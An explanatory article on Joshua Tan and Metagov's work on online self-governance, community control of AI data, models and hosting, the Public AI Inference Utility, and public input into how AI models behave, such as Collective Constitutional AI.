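# Joshua Tan on applying community self-governance to AI

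## Joshua Tan, Metagov and the self-governance of online communities

Joshua Tan is a mathematician and computer scientist who works on how groups govern themselves online and, since 2023, on who should control artificial intelligence. He took a master's degree in pure mathematics at New York University, according to the speaker notes for *Metagovernance*, a talk by Tan and Frey (2020). His Oxford doctoral thesis, *Institutions under composition* (Tan, 2022), used the mathematics of how parts combine to study contracts, courts and digital platforms. In 2019 he co-founded the Metagovernance Project, now called Metagov, a nonprofit research group on digital self-governance. Self-governance here means that a group's members make, change and enforce its rules. Tan also leads the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit service that runs publicly built AI models for anyone to use, and Stanford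 AO, a lab for autonomous organisations. He holds a senior technical post at Current AI.

Two Harvard centres give different titles for that last post. The Ash Center's *Joshua Tan* page, which covers his 2026–27 fellowship, lists him as interim chief technology officer. The Berkman Klein Center's page omits "interim", but it is undated, so it's unclear which page is newer. "Interim" is the safer title. Current AI is a nonprofit that launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025 with $400 million from the French government, foundations and technology companies, according to its *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* that it wants to build a free "public option" for AI and hopes to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Its private funders include Google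 and Salesforce.

### The problem Metagov began with

Metagov grew out of "Governing Virtual Worlds", a Harvard Law School seminar that Lawrence Lessig taught in 2019 with Tan as teaching assistant. By Metagov's account, Tan and Louis Kang, a guest lecturer, took the idea to Lessig, Kang's mentor Joi Ito, and Primavera De Filippi, another guest lecturer. The group became an independent nonprofit in January 2020, with Tan as its first executive director. He stepped down in 2023 but remains a research director.

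The project began with the complaint that most online communities lack procedures that ordinary offline clubs take for granted. Tan and Frey listed elections, term limits and grievance processes. Members of a forum can hold a vote in a discussion thread, but if the software lets only the administrator remove a user or change a setting, they can only ask the administrator to carry out the result. According to Metagov's founding statement, self-governance is not a natural right on the internet, because the platform's architecture determines whether people can exercise it.

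Nathan Schneider, who directs the Media Enterprise Design Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder and now co-leads Metagov, named this condition implicit feudalism. In *Implicit Feudalism*, an essay on the university's site, he defines it as "a bias, both cultural and technical, for generating absolutist fiefdoms". Platforms give founders and administrators nearly all power over a community, and users learn to see this as normal. An administrator can silence or expel anyone, and members have no way to remove the administrator. They can leave, but leaving is hard when everyone they need to talk to stays.

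Schneider's explanation is mostly historical. Early bulletin boards often ran on a computer in somebody's home, so users were like guests, and the host could shut the board down. File permissions, which let some accounts do things that others can't, suited this arrangement. America Online later got into trouble under labour law for paying its volunteer moderators in small discounts, and after that, Schneider writes, power became the expected reward for moderating. He contrasts this history with his mother's garden club, which has run since the 1960s on bylaws that now fill eight pages.

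There are exceptions. Wikipedia and the Debian operating system have working democratic institutions, and the developers of the Python programming language moved to an elected board after their "benevolent dictator" resigned in 2018. These institutions took long planning or custom software. Schneider's point is that a community can escape the default, but few will do the work it takes. He wants communities to have a choice of institutions, not to make democracy compulsory.

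### Modular Politics

*Modular Politics* (2021), by Schneider, De Filippi, Seth Frey, Tan and Amy Zhang, proposed a way to reduce that burden. Communities would assemble their governance from reusable software parts such as votes, juries and term limits, much as they might install plug-ins. Tan says that he and Schneider were the main instigators and that he developed most of the technical elements.

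The theory behind the proposal comes from the political scientists Elinor and Vincent Ostrom and the workshop they founded at Indiana University. Their Institutional Analysis and Development framework grew out of field studies, many of long-lived Indigenous and non-Western communities. Its basic unit is the "action situation", a game-like setting in which people make individual choices and collective decisions, such as a vote on a new rule or a dispute over a deleted post. Real institutions consist of many such situations, nested and linked, and they often overlap with other institutions, which the Ostroms called polycentricity. Managing a city's storm water, for instance, depends on federal, state, county and municipal bodies, several departments within each, courts and citizens.

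Four design goals follow from that picture:

- Modularity: operators and members can build a system by creating, importing and arranging parts. This is the software version of nesting.
- Expressiveness: the parts can represent as wide a range of processes as possible, since the Ostroms found such variety in the field.
- Portability: a tool made for one platform works on another, so that communities can borrow what has worked elsewhere.
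- Interoperability: governance systems on different platforms can exchange data and affect one another's decisions.

These goals conflict. Parts fit together only if they share a standard, and any standard rules some things out, so Schneider and colleagues accept that they may have to give up a little expressiveness. They also concede that the theory they borrowed, with its roots in rational-choice social science, may be poorly suited to explaining history, culture and identity, which matter a good deal to whether people accept a verdict.

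A platform, such as a forum or a game, runs a copy of the system called an Instance, which sets which people and actions are subject to governance. Inside it, members form Orgs, such as boards, clubs, factions, or committees within committees. An Org acts through Modules, each of which does a job such as running an election or collecting signatures. A Module's settings are its Policies, which for an elected leader would include the length of the term and the share of support needed to win. Each Module can also specify the types of its input and output (a user, a decision, a resource), so members can chain Modules together, using the output of one as the input of the next. A special type of Module, the Monitor, only reads and reports.

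All permissions derive from those that the platform's administrators set, and if an Instance forbids something, every Org within it must follow the ban. Modular Politics therefore gives administrators a practical way to hand power to members, who have no way to take it themselves.

### From a moderator's ban to a jury

The authors illustrate the scheme with an imaginary group of several thousand people who share news about sculpture. Some members post pictures that others find obscene. The members vote in rules, but the founders enforce them sloppily, so the members vote to set up juries. When a user flags a post, the platform now hides it at once and asks five randomly selected volunteers whether it should stay down. Jurors who support removal must say which rule the post broke. If any of the five objects to removal, the platform restores the post. A minority still thinks the juries are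 too harsh. It cannot get them abolished, but it wins a vote for a bot that publishes figures on flags and verdicts. The figures show where the rules are vague, the group rewrites those rules, and removals fall.

That story has no bans and no appeals. The same kinds of parts could handle both, and a worked case shows how they would join up. Suppose a forum wants to replace its moderator's power to ban people (the numbers are invented):

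1. The members vote to detach the power to suspend accounts from the moderator and attach it to a jury Module. They can do this only if the platform's administrators have put suspensions within the reach of the Instance.
2. Anyone who wants a member banned opens a petition and names the broken rule. The petition Module can open a petition, add a signature or report the count, depending on how a user calls it. Its Policies require 20 signatures within a week.
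3. The twentieth signature triggers an output, the name of the accused, which the jury Module takes as its input. That Module draws five jurors from a pool of volunteers and skips anyone who signed.
4. The jurors hear both sides and vote. The ban needs all five votes, and if it gets them the software suspends the account without the moderator's help.
5. The banned member has two weeks to appeal. The appeal is a second copy of the jury Module with different Policies: nine new jurors, seven of whom must confirm the ban. If fewer do, the account comes back.

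If bans then prove too easy to impose, the forum can change a number without changing the code. Another forum can copy the whole procedure. No Module ensures that jurors turn up and read the case, or protects a member from a group of 20 friends who file a petition against that person every week.

Schneider's lab made the first attempt to build such a system. Modpol is a toolkit for Minetest, an open-source building game that resembles Minecraft. The University of Colorado Boulder's *Introducing Modpol, a Game Mod for Governance* explains the lab's design choices. Powers belong to groups, never to individual users. A new group forms inside an existing one and inherits its rules. By default, a decision needs every member's consent, though players can choose to set up an autocracy by delegating decisions to a group with one member. The lab defends unanimity as the way friends at a picnic already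 decide things. That seems right for a group that small, but in the sculpture group it would give each of several thousand people a veto. Modpol was a prototype when the lab announced it, and the announcement includes no results from players.

### How blockchain communities write their rules

Groups built on blockchains offered better evidence, since they had money to manage and some had written their rules down. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is an online organisation run partly by blockchain software. Its "smart contracts" are programs that can hold the treasury and carry out rules without anyone having to enforce them. If a payment needs five approvals and gets four, the program rejects it.

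Tan, Langenkamp and colleagues (2024), in *The Constitutions of Web3*, studied the texts that such groups publish alongside their code. ("Web3" is the industry's name for services built on blockchains.) The abstract lists 25 constitutions and the body of the article 19 organisations, perhaps because some organisations had more than one document. In choosing organisations, the researchers prioritised variety of type over size or fame, and they found that many major DAOs had no obvious constitution. They divided each document by its headings, noted the words it used for goals, values and rights, and grouped similar words under common labels. They did not label rules and procedures, partly because many of these young communities were still changing them.

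The most common goals were to create a technology, to spread it, and to build a community around it. The most common values were openness, inclusiveness, freedom and decentralisation, though the authors found that the meanings of such words varied between documents. They observe that decentralisation, for example, sometimes stood for "resistance to corporate power but not founder power". This is another instance of implicit feudalism, in communities founded on a promise to do without rulers.

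Rights were few and more precise: to make proposals, to vote, to veto, to leave (usually with one's assets), to keep one's identity private, and to take part without harassment. Members usually had to stake cryptocurrency or tokens to make a proposal. Tan and colleagues suspect that the rights are precise because a program can only secure a right that is exactly defined. Another reason they give is that DAOs copy each other, and several constitutions descended from a template by one community, 1Hive. Advocates of portable governance hoped for this kind of copying, but it means the 19 organisations in the sample are not fully independent.

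The authors derived a template from these texts and from interviews with people who had drafted some of them. Under the template, a constitution should be digital, amendable, short, expository and early. "Short" means that more than half the members would read it. "Expository" means that it explains each right or value, often with an example, well enough for any member to grasp. The preamble names two or three goals and two or three values, and no more than five articles follow, partly so that the community gets practice at amending. Cardano, a large blockchain whose drafting process the authors observed and helped to advise, adapted the list in 2023. It kept "digital" and "short", changed "expository" to "explanatory", and replaced "amendable" and "early" with "participatory" and "alignment". "Alignment" means that members' financial motives should fit the community's values.

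All of this evidence concerns what communities write. The authors leave to later research whether members consult their constitution when they quarrel and whether it ever restrains a founder.

### How far the tools got

Schneider and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown, by argument or experiment, that communities would innovate more with Modular Politics than without it. They also said that people could use its parts to build an oppressive regime, and that software cannot replace a culture in which members trust the process.

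They had hoped for an open standard that any platform could adopt. The nearest thing to it came from blockchains, where the idea found its users. In his thesis, Tan presented DAOs as a model of the governance layer that the 2021 paper had called for, and he led work on DAOstar, a project to give DAOs common technical standards. Yet the paper had warned against depending on blockchains, because tokens could put a price on participation and narrow the range of institutions.

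Those users may not have wanted self-governance. When Tan ranked the reasons to adopt a DAO from most to least evidenced, he began with raising money quickly and evading regulation, and put community ownership sixth. Frey's large study of Minecraft servers also gives reason for doubt. It found that autocracy was the norm, and the University of Colorado Boulder lab asked whether that would change if players had other tools. But Minecraft administrators could already install governance plug-ins, so a shortage of software can't be the whole explanation. Those plug-ins would have limited the administrators' own power, though, so their failure to install them is little evidence of what the players wanted.

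A small recent case is more encouraging. In *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, Schneider (2026) describes a member-run AI service that he founded that autumn. Its first charter gave him all the power but required a change at 50 members. It reached 50 in about a month, and members can now pass binding policies and dismiss him. People who join a cooperative presumably already favor cooperatives, so this is a weak test of demand. But it does suggest an easy remedy for founder rule, which is to specify in the first charter when it must end.

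By 2022 Tan's doubts went beyond adoption. He wrote in the conclusion of his thesis that nearly everything in it relied on explicit rules that people can read, and that such rules are slow to write and hard to change. Meanwhile, the Facebook news feed was already regulating how people dealt with one another through software whose rules they mostly never saw. He thought the two approaches would probably have to complement each other. He also asked what would happen if founders, scientists or lawyers could intervene directly "on an interface, on an algorithm, or on a data set" instead of changing an organisation's rules and processes. He wrote that he wasn't sure, and nobody had yet built the experiments.

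## Community control of data, models and hosting

In November 2025, three years after Tan's thesis, Metagov published *Collective Governance for AI: Points of Intervention*, a guide to places where communities might intervene in AI directly. Schneider started and edited the guide. Tan is one of 15 contributors, so it reflects the views of Metagov's community more than his own.

The guide's central idea is that communities can govern different layers of AI separately. Schneider and the contributors list these layers as model design, data, training, tuning, the context a model draws on, hosting and the user interface, with public policy and culture around them. This resembles modular politics, which divides governance itself into parts. Separating the layers shows how communities can control parts of AI, even though most people encounter it as a finished product from an enormous company. A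 housing association could never train a rival to ChatGPT, but it could decide which of its records a model may read, or run a small model on its own machine.

Four of the layers, with one project for each, give an idea of the range:

- Data: the Choral Data Trust is an attempt to hold choirs' recordings in common. In a data trust, a trustee holds the data and has a legal duty to act for the people who supplied it. In a data cooperative, those people are members and set the terms together.
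- Training: Techworker Community Africa helps the workers who label training data to negotiate their rates and get legal support.
- Context, meaning the information a model receives while someone is using it: Land O'Lakes, an American farmers' cooperative, manages its members' farm data through a platform called Oz.
- Hosting: Cosy AI runs AI services on servers that a cooperative owns and governs.

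These projects give people very different amounts of power. Better pay for data workers doesn't let them decide what a model learns. Land O'Lakes developed Oz with Microsoft, so the farmers may control their records while a company controls much of the technology. Metagov offers the projects as examples without evaluating them.

The layers also depend on each other, mostly in one direction, because a group that hosts a model has to accept how its makers trained it. Metagov hopes for some influence in the other direction. Organised users could press developers to train differently, and if developers succeed with smaller models, those will be cheaper for communities to own.

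### Four kinds of control over one model

Suppose that 300 novelists let a developer train a model on their books (the group is invented). "Community control" of that model could mean at least four things:

- Consent: the developer needs each writer's permission to use the books.
- Ownership: the writers hold the rights in the collection, perhaps through a cooperative, and can charge for it or refuse to sell.
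- A vote on development: they help decide which model to start from, what to add and when to retrain.
- The ability to run the model: they have the finished weights and a computer that can handle them.

Any of these can exist without the others. A writer may consent, accept a fee and hear nothing more about the model. A company could give the writers a vote and later switch off the server. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, without having had a say in how its developers made it.

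Guo, Schnitzler and Gero (2026), in *Seed Bank, Co-op, Stoop Swap*, asked creative writers how they would govern a language model of their own. They held four 90-minute online workshops in the first half of 2025, with about 25 people at each. Participants put 259 metaphors for such a model on a shared whiteboard, including a community garden and the bathroom of a dive bar. Small groups then took one or two metaphors and worked out who would contribute writing, who would look after the model and who would use it. In a pilot, people had struggled with direct questions about consent, credit and compensation, and talking about roles went better.

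The groups proposed many ways to obtain consent, but they agreed that a model had to have it. Several wanted consent to expire unless the writer renewed it. One group imagined a forest that clears out old growth and "learns to forget", and a participant in another wanted a kill switch for when a community goes quiet. Withdrawing consent is hard to implement. If one of the 300 novelists withdraws a book, deleting it from the collection doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. The group would have to track every contribution and retrain without the book, or rely on "unlearning" methods that researchers are still developing. Retraining once a year might be affordable for a small model, but rarely for a large one.

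Most of these writers cared less about ownership as a source of income than about recognition, and some liked the idea of leaving a mark on the model's style. In earlier interviews by Kyi and colleagues, compensation was among creative workers' main concerns. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to the setting, since people who contribute to a community model also make and use it, and so get something back. That is plausible, but the workshops also attracted unpaid volunteers who were curious about AI, some of whom write "just for fun". Novelists who live on their royalties might answer differently.

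They might also find that owning the copyright doesn't let them refuse AI training on their work. Guo and colleagues recount that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US court held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The $1.5 billion settlement that followed covered roughly 500,000 books that Anthropic had downloaded illegally.

The writers were torn about votes and membership. Many disliked formal contracts and gates, and preferred places like campfires and churches, where anyone may enter but people who don't share the values tend to drift away. Yet they worried about who would contribute, since contributors shape the model's character, and one group compared discarding unhelpful data to keeping invasive plants out of a garden. But it's much harder to tell which texts made a model behave badly than to see which plant is spreading, so a vote to remove one writer's work would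 be partly a guess. Informal boundaries have a drawback too. One group pointed out that a church has priests. Without a written rule about who may join, somebody will still decide, and implicit feudalism tends to start this way.

Writers strongly wanted to run small models on their own computers, partly because they would then feel safe using them with journals and unfinished work. They accepted that a small model would be less capable.

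The researchers had asked participants to think about community governance rather than corporate or national governance, which must partly explain why their metaphors included potlucks and film clubs. The workshops did not require anyone to run a model, settle a dispute or pay a bill.

### What open weights leave out

The novelists could download an open-weight model and adapt it rather than start from nothing. *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, a 2026 conference paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues, explains why this helps a community less than it seems to.

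A competent person who downloads ordinary open-source software can run it, change it and pass it on using a normal computer. This isn't true of large AI models, whose weights the authors call "inert" on their own. Post-training, the later training that shapes how a model answers, takes data, specialist staff and computing power. Inference, which means running the model to answer requests, takes costly chips for as long as anyone uses it. The authors compare this to a library where the books are still free, but which has grown so large that readers can't find one without hiring a private guide.

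Money alone wouldn't close the gap, because companies also learn from use. When people rate an answer or correct a mistake, whoever runs the service finds out what the model does badly. A private company can keep that information and use it to improve its next model. An open model may run on many services, and its makers often see little of the data those services collect. Much of that data is private, and sharing it is legally risky.

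Coding assistants are the paper's best example. Programmers who work on open-source projects often use a company's assistant through a subscription, which costs several times less than paying for each request. Every time they reject a suggestion or explain what they wanted, they show the company how skilled programmers think, so they may be improving a private product while trying to build something public.

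This argument is strongest for large models. Tan and colleagues grant that smaller ones run on home computers, but say these lack post-training alignment. That claim is too broad, because developers publish post-trained versions of many open-weight models. The novelists would want a small, private model anyway, and they may find it easy to run. Adapting it year after year would be harder, with feedback from only 300 people.

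### Apertus and the Inference Utility

Tan's practical response is the Public AI Inference Utility, a service he leads. It launched in September 2025 with Apertus, a language model from the Swiss public universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS).

Apertus gives an idea of what a community would have to pay to train a large model itself. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) estimate that the computing would have cost between $36 million and $100 million at commercial rates. About 20 researchers did substantial work on the model for six months, and some 80 others contributed. Along with the weights, the team published its code, its data pipelines and intermediate versions of the model.

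The Apertus team also took consent more seriously than most developers do. Website owners can use a machine-readable notice to tell AI developers not to copy their pages, but many added one only after their pages were already in popular training sets. The team checked the original sites for these notices and removed more than 2.5 million documents. This cut the English data by 8% and the rest by 4% (CSCS, 2026). Site owners still had to opt out, whereas the writers in the workshops wanted contributors to opt in. Apertus doesn't pay creators either.

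The first version of Apertus performed roughly like GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on the benchmarks that Sanders and Schneier compare. Apertus 1.5 came out in 2026, and the team has also released 16 compact models for modest hardware, according to EPFL AI Center's *Apertus 1.5*. Artificialy, a company that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo (2026) that it often prefers the model for clients' translation work, especially between Switzerland's four national languages.

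National supercomputing centres can train such models, but they aren't set up to answer the public's questions at all hours. The Utility fills that gap with donated computing. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) describes the arrangement, which works roughly like this:

1. Someone types a question into the Utility's chat page, or a developer's program sends one.
2. On the chat page, the software can add a national "system prompt", a set of standing instructions for the model, with separate ones for Switzerland and Singapore. Users who have logged in can also have the model consult a collection of national documents.
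3. A load balancer, a program that spreads work among computers, sends the request to one of the clusters that partners have donated.
4. A server there runs the model and returns the answer.

The partners have included CSCS, Amazon Web Services, the cloud company Cudo, and public institutions in Australia, Germany and Singapore. A Swiss user's question may therefore go to a computer in another country. At launch, handling questions with more regard for national law was still a planned improvement.

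The Utility began with Apertus and SEA-LION v4, which comes from the government-wide initiative AI Singapore. AI Singapore built early SEA-LION models from scratch, but most of version 4 consists of adapted open-weight models from Google and Alibaba, which don't disclose their training data. A public body therefore controls the tuning and a nonprofit controls the hosting, but neither controls the data used to train the original models. Sanders and Schneier report that a coming SEA-LION release will build on Apertus.

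Metagov is the Utility's fiscal sponsor, so it receives and manages money for the project. Public AI, as the Utility's team calls itself, names Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Cultural Innovation as its funders. Advertising subsidies also help pay for free access. In the long run, the team wants states and institutions to provide a stable base, with paid tiers for heavier users. Until then, the service depends on donated computing time, which donors can stop giving. Some of it comes from the large companies that the service is meant to be an alternative to.

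Public AI isn't fully open yet. It tells users on its launch page that everything is open source, but two months later Tan said at a volunteers' meeting that some of the cloud services it relied on weren't, and that there was too little documentation for outsiders who wanted to help.

The Utility's usage figures are old and rough. A Public AI newsletter that Tan edited reported more than 15,000 users and 300 developers in the first week. The notes of that volunteers' meeting, Public AI's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025), give 1,534 active users across all models but describe the number as unreliable. It may not count the same thing as the earlier figure, so the difference doesn't prove that usage fell. Low awareness is a problem for a service that hopes to learn from its users, and one participant, who had helped to organise Swiss AI events, said that most people she had talked to didn't know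 about Public AI.

### The data flywheel

The plan for learning from users is called a data flywheel, in which people share useful conversations, developers use them to test and improve public models, and better models attract more people. It is meant to supply the feedback that Tan and colleagues say open models lack. Vincent, Tan's co-author on that paper, hosts a short online book about the idea, *Data Flywheels and Public AI*. The first version of the flywheel collects good, bad or interesting conversations, called "notable chats". Even a small number can help with evaluation, but fine-tuning would need many more.

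Commercial chatbots commonly train on conversations by default. The Utility by default keeps chats private and computes only overall statistics, such as how long chats are and which topics are common. Users who want to contribute must choose each chat separately. According to the user guide, *Public AI Data Flywheel*, the user sees a preview, picks a licence, and decides whether to appear under a username, a pseudonym or as "anonymous". The software then submits the chat to a public dataset on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Automatic checks look for details such as email addresses, and reviewers can reject the chat or ask for changes before it joins the dataset.

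Contributors also state what others may do with the chat. The preset option is to disallow training generative AI on it unless the developer gives credit. Nothing technical enforces this, so it works only if developers respect it. A contributor can later ask for removal, but copies may already have spread. The flywheel therefore provides the deliberate consent that the workshop writers demanded, but it can't make that consent expire, as they also wanted, because the data is public so that any developer can use it.

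By November 2025 the flywheel was online, but only as a demonstration, which students were helping to prepare for general use. The simpler thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons had collected about 2,800 ratings, which Tan said the team could make public.

Little of the feedback that the flywheel was supposed to provide seems to have reached the people who build Apertus. In September 2026, a year after the Utility opened, Anchisi (2026) wrote for EPFL in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant* that a partnership with Proton, a private Swiss company, would give researchers direct feedback from real-world use "for the first time". EPFL may not count ratings and volunteered chats as direct feedback.

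Apertus's users are now scattered across several services, a problem Tan and colleagues warned about. Besides the Utility and Proton, CSCS has its own inference service for the model. Current AI, where Tan also works, runs an experimental Apertus chatbot called Alpha Chat. EPFL AI Center's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot* states that EPFL doesn't manage the chatbot's user data. Unless these services agree to pool what they learn, each will have only part of that knowledge.

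### Who has a vote

Neither users nor contributors have a vote over the Utility. Its operator is in control, as on the early bulletin boards that Schneider wrote about. Public AI lists "public governance" among its features, but by this it means that anyone can see its funding, choice of models and operating principles. It also invites each country's users to decide together what their system prompt should be, but sets out no procedure for this. Volunteers can propose changes to the code.

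The Swiss Public Inference Utility, a cooperative founded to partner with the Apertus team, could offer members more control. Swiss cooperatives give each member one vote, according to *Cooperative company*, a government guide for businesses on kmu.admin.ch. But that vote doesn't cover decisions about Apertus itself. Sanders and Schneier, who interviewed one of the Apertus project's leaders, report that its scientists don't want to hand over decisions about their model.

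Metagov has a separate service, Inference Cooperative, that does give its users a vote. It is evidently the member-run service that Schneider founded in 2026. According to its *AI, governed together*, membership starts at $5 a month, and every member gets the same $15 monthly credit and a seat in governance. Members choose among models that run in encrypted form, run on renewable power or come from public developers, and they decide together which models to offer and how to change prices. If the 300 novelists joined, they could vote on those decisions but not on whether the next version of Apertus trains on their books. For that, they would still have only the opt-out.

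## Public input into how models behave

The members of Inference Cooperative can vote on which models it offers, but the developers of those models have already decided what the models refuse to do and how they handle questions about politics. Some developers now invite the public to help make such choices, a process usually called "democratic input". Tan and his three co-authors objected in *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) that most proposals for democratic input leave the model itself in undemocratic private hands.

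The argument takes up only a few sentences of the paper, and some of its steps are implicit. Written out in full, it goes like this:

1. Most proposals for democratic input concern models that private companies own and run. The paper cites OpenAI's 2023 programme "Democratic inputs to AI".
2. The companies themselves aren't democratic. They can ask people what they want, but those people can't make them act on the answers.
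3. Public AI is different because public bodies govern it, and those bodies answer to the public.
4. The public can therefore hold them to its decisions, using whatever means its political system provides.
5. So public AI comes with a form of democratic input that people can enforce.

Step 4 is the weak one. Vincent and colleagues grant that the form of input would depend on the jurisdiction and on practical choices, and they mention public hearings, learning from citizens' interactions with the model, and a simple vote. Only a vote could be binding. An agency can hold a hearing and ignore it, and companies already learn from how people use their models. Public institutions built Apertus, for example, but its scientists don't want to hand over decisions about it. Swiss citizens could raise the matter with their politicians, which ChatGPT's users can't do, but that falls far short of having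 a say in how the model answers.

The paper also concedes that public AI may become irrelevant if it can't compete with private services, leaving people with full control over a model that hardly anyone uses.

### Three degrees of public power

Public power over a model's behaviour comes in at least three degrees:

- Consultation: a developer asks people what they want, then decides what to do with the answers.
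- Rule-writing: people draft or choose the rules, and a developer may adopt them.
- Binding power: people can compel the developer to follow their rules, or replace it with another.

Developers seek public input mostly through consultation. Nearly 81,000 Claude users told Anthropic how they use AI and described their hopes and fears about it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. The model agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how closely the Spec matches the participants' views, because the model's earlier training had included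 data on human preferences.

OpenAI's researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, partly with the help of AI. After an internal review, the company adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside. Nobody asked the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant.

In such consultations, who answers matters more than how many people do. A well-drawn sample of 1,000 can be a better guide to public opinion than 81,000 volunteers from one company's customers. Low turnout is still an obvious objection, since Anthropic heard from fewer than one in 12,000 of the more than a billion people who use AI systems every month. But turnout matters much more when a vote is binding, because a small, organised group could decide the result for everyone else.

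Binding public power over frontier models is still mostly an idea. Abiri (2024) proposed in *Public Constitutional AI* that citizens draft an AI constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and that developers be required to use it to train every frontier model that operates in the jurisdiction. He argues that when a company writes the principles, it is asking everyone to trust it to make political choices on their behalf. He calls the proposal a thought experiment. The members of Inference Cooperative have a small version of this power, because they can switch from one developer's model to another's.

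### The public constitution of 2023

The best-documented case of rule-writing is an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a group in San Francisco that works on public participation in AI. It used Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to prefer answers that fit a list of written principles. Usually the company chose the principles. This time, as Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe, 1,002 American adults supplied them:

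1. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, using a platform called Polis. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. They cast 38,252 votes in all.
2. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
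3. Software sorted the participants by their voting patterns into two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other.
4. The researchers kept the statements with the most support across both groups, stopping at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained that many.
5. They merged similar statements, reworded them as instructions ("Choose the response that...") and trained a model on them.

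The sample matched the adult population by age, gender, income and region, though the survey company's tools didn't cover race. The researchers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. In March 2023 only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people whom AI would later affect. Huang and colleagues recommend teaching such people about AI first when a community has little experience with it.

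Another objection is that majorities may write rules that harm minorities. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That isn't quite right, because the researchers ranked statements by "group-aware consensus". For two groups, A and B, the score is:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. The cut-off was 0.723. Since neither factor can be more than 1, a statement needed at least 72% support in each group, or about 85% in both if support was equal. If 90% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one agreed with a statement, about three quarters of all participants would be in favour, but the statement would score only 0.45 and fail.

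This protects a minority only if it votes as a bloc. Disabled people, for example, have no veto if they are spread across both groups. The score also doesn't help a minority get a rule that it badly needs but others don't care about. The participants did choose a principle about being accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities, a subject Anthropic's constitution didn't specifically focus on, but they could have left it out.

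The researchers trained a second model in the same way on Anthropic's constitution to see what difference the public's rules made. The two documents shared about half their concepts, and the public's put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. The models did equally well on tests of language understanding and school mathematics. Human ratings showed no significant difference in helpfulness and a barely significant difference in harmlessness, which favoured the second model. On a test for social stereotypes, the public's model was less biased in all nine categories. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists are sure it was real, while the second model refused to answer.

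On questions from opinion polls, the public's model matched Americans' views 2 to 3 percentage points less closely than the other model did, for every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, as rules about impartiality would encourage it to. People evidently don't always want a chatbot that shares their politics, so how closely a model's opinions match the public's is a poor test of whether public input worked.

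The experiment didn't directly measure whether the model follows the public's rules, which would be a better test. *C3AI* (2025) notes that researchers had not yet investigated how closely such models follow any particular principle. The participants also had no say in how to resolve conflicts between principles, which the researchers left to the model.

Anthropic could choose how much of the public's constitution to use. In 2024 it added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. CIP later tried the approach without using a company's closed model.

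### Community models

In the follow-up, CIP's *Community Models*, groups again wrote and voted on principles in Polis, and software again selected those with support across opinion groups. This time the AI applies the principles as it answers, without being retrained. It compares each user's question with the community's constitution, drafts an answer, checks the draft against the principles and revises it. This is much cheaper than training, and a group can change its rules at any time, but the underlying model keeps any tendencies from its developer's training.

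CIP describes three of the groups. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that could explain technology policy in Sinhala, Tamil and English, with local examples. Nigerian influencers wanted help with ethical questions about privacy, misinformation and religious norms. The third group, the Second Life Project, supports people returning to society after long prison terms. Its members needed somewhere to ask questions safely, because therapists employed by parole departments can report what they hear to parole agents. Their constitution required the AI to always put legal counsel ahead of contact with a parole officer.

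All three groups finished their constitutions and got a working model, but made little use of it. CIP gives no usage figures, but it does explain the low use. Most people use AI alone, for their own tasks, and they found it more useful to type what they needed into ChatGPT. The groups also found it easier to agree on abstract values than on concrete behaviour. Everyone can accept that an AI should be respectful, but that doesn't settle what it should tell someone whose parole officer has just called. The Second Life Project's rule about lawyers is valuable because it specifies a concrete behaviour, and CIP doubts that a panel of outside experts would have thought of it.

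OpenAI's survey avoided the problem of abstraction by asking about particular answers, but OpenAI then had to infer the general principle itself from rankings of four answers. The developer has to interpret the public's input whether the public writes vague principles or judges particular cases. CIP suggests a middle course, in which a community starts with prompts that ChatGPT consistently gets wrong for its members and writes rules to correct the answers.

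CIP also concluded that it had chosen the wrong setting. Personal chatbots give people little reason to govern together, since each user can ask for something different. A pupil can't do that with a tutoring system that a school district has chosen for thousands of children. CIP's other examples are a hospital that uses AI in triage and a state court that uses it to manage cases. These settings suit the argument of the 2023 paper, because many such institutions already answer to voters or a board and could write a community's rules into a contract. Such settings also need stronger protection for minorities than a chatbot does, since people can't easily opt out.

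### Who writes the rules now

Staff still write the rules for the leading models. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that anyone at OpenAI can propose a change and that people from several departments approve the final text. Public feedback has led to many changes, but outsiders have no vote, and the October 2026 revision didn't change that. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

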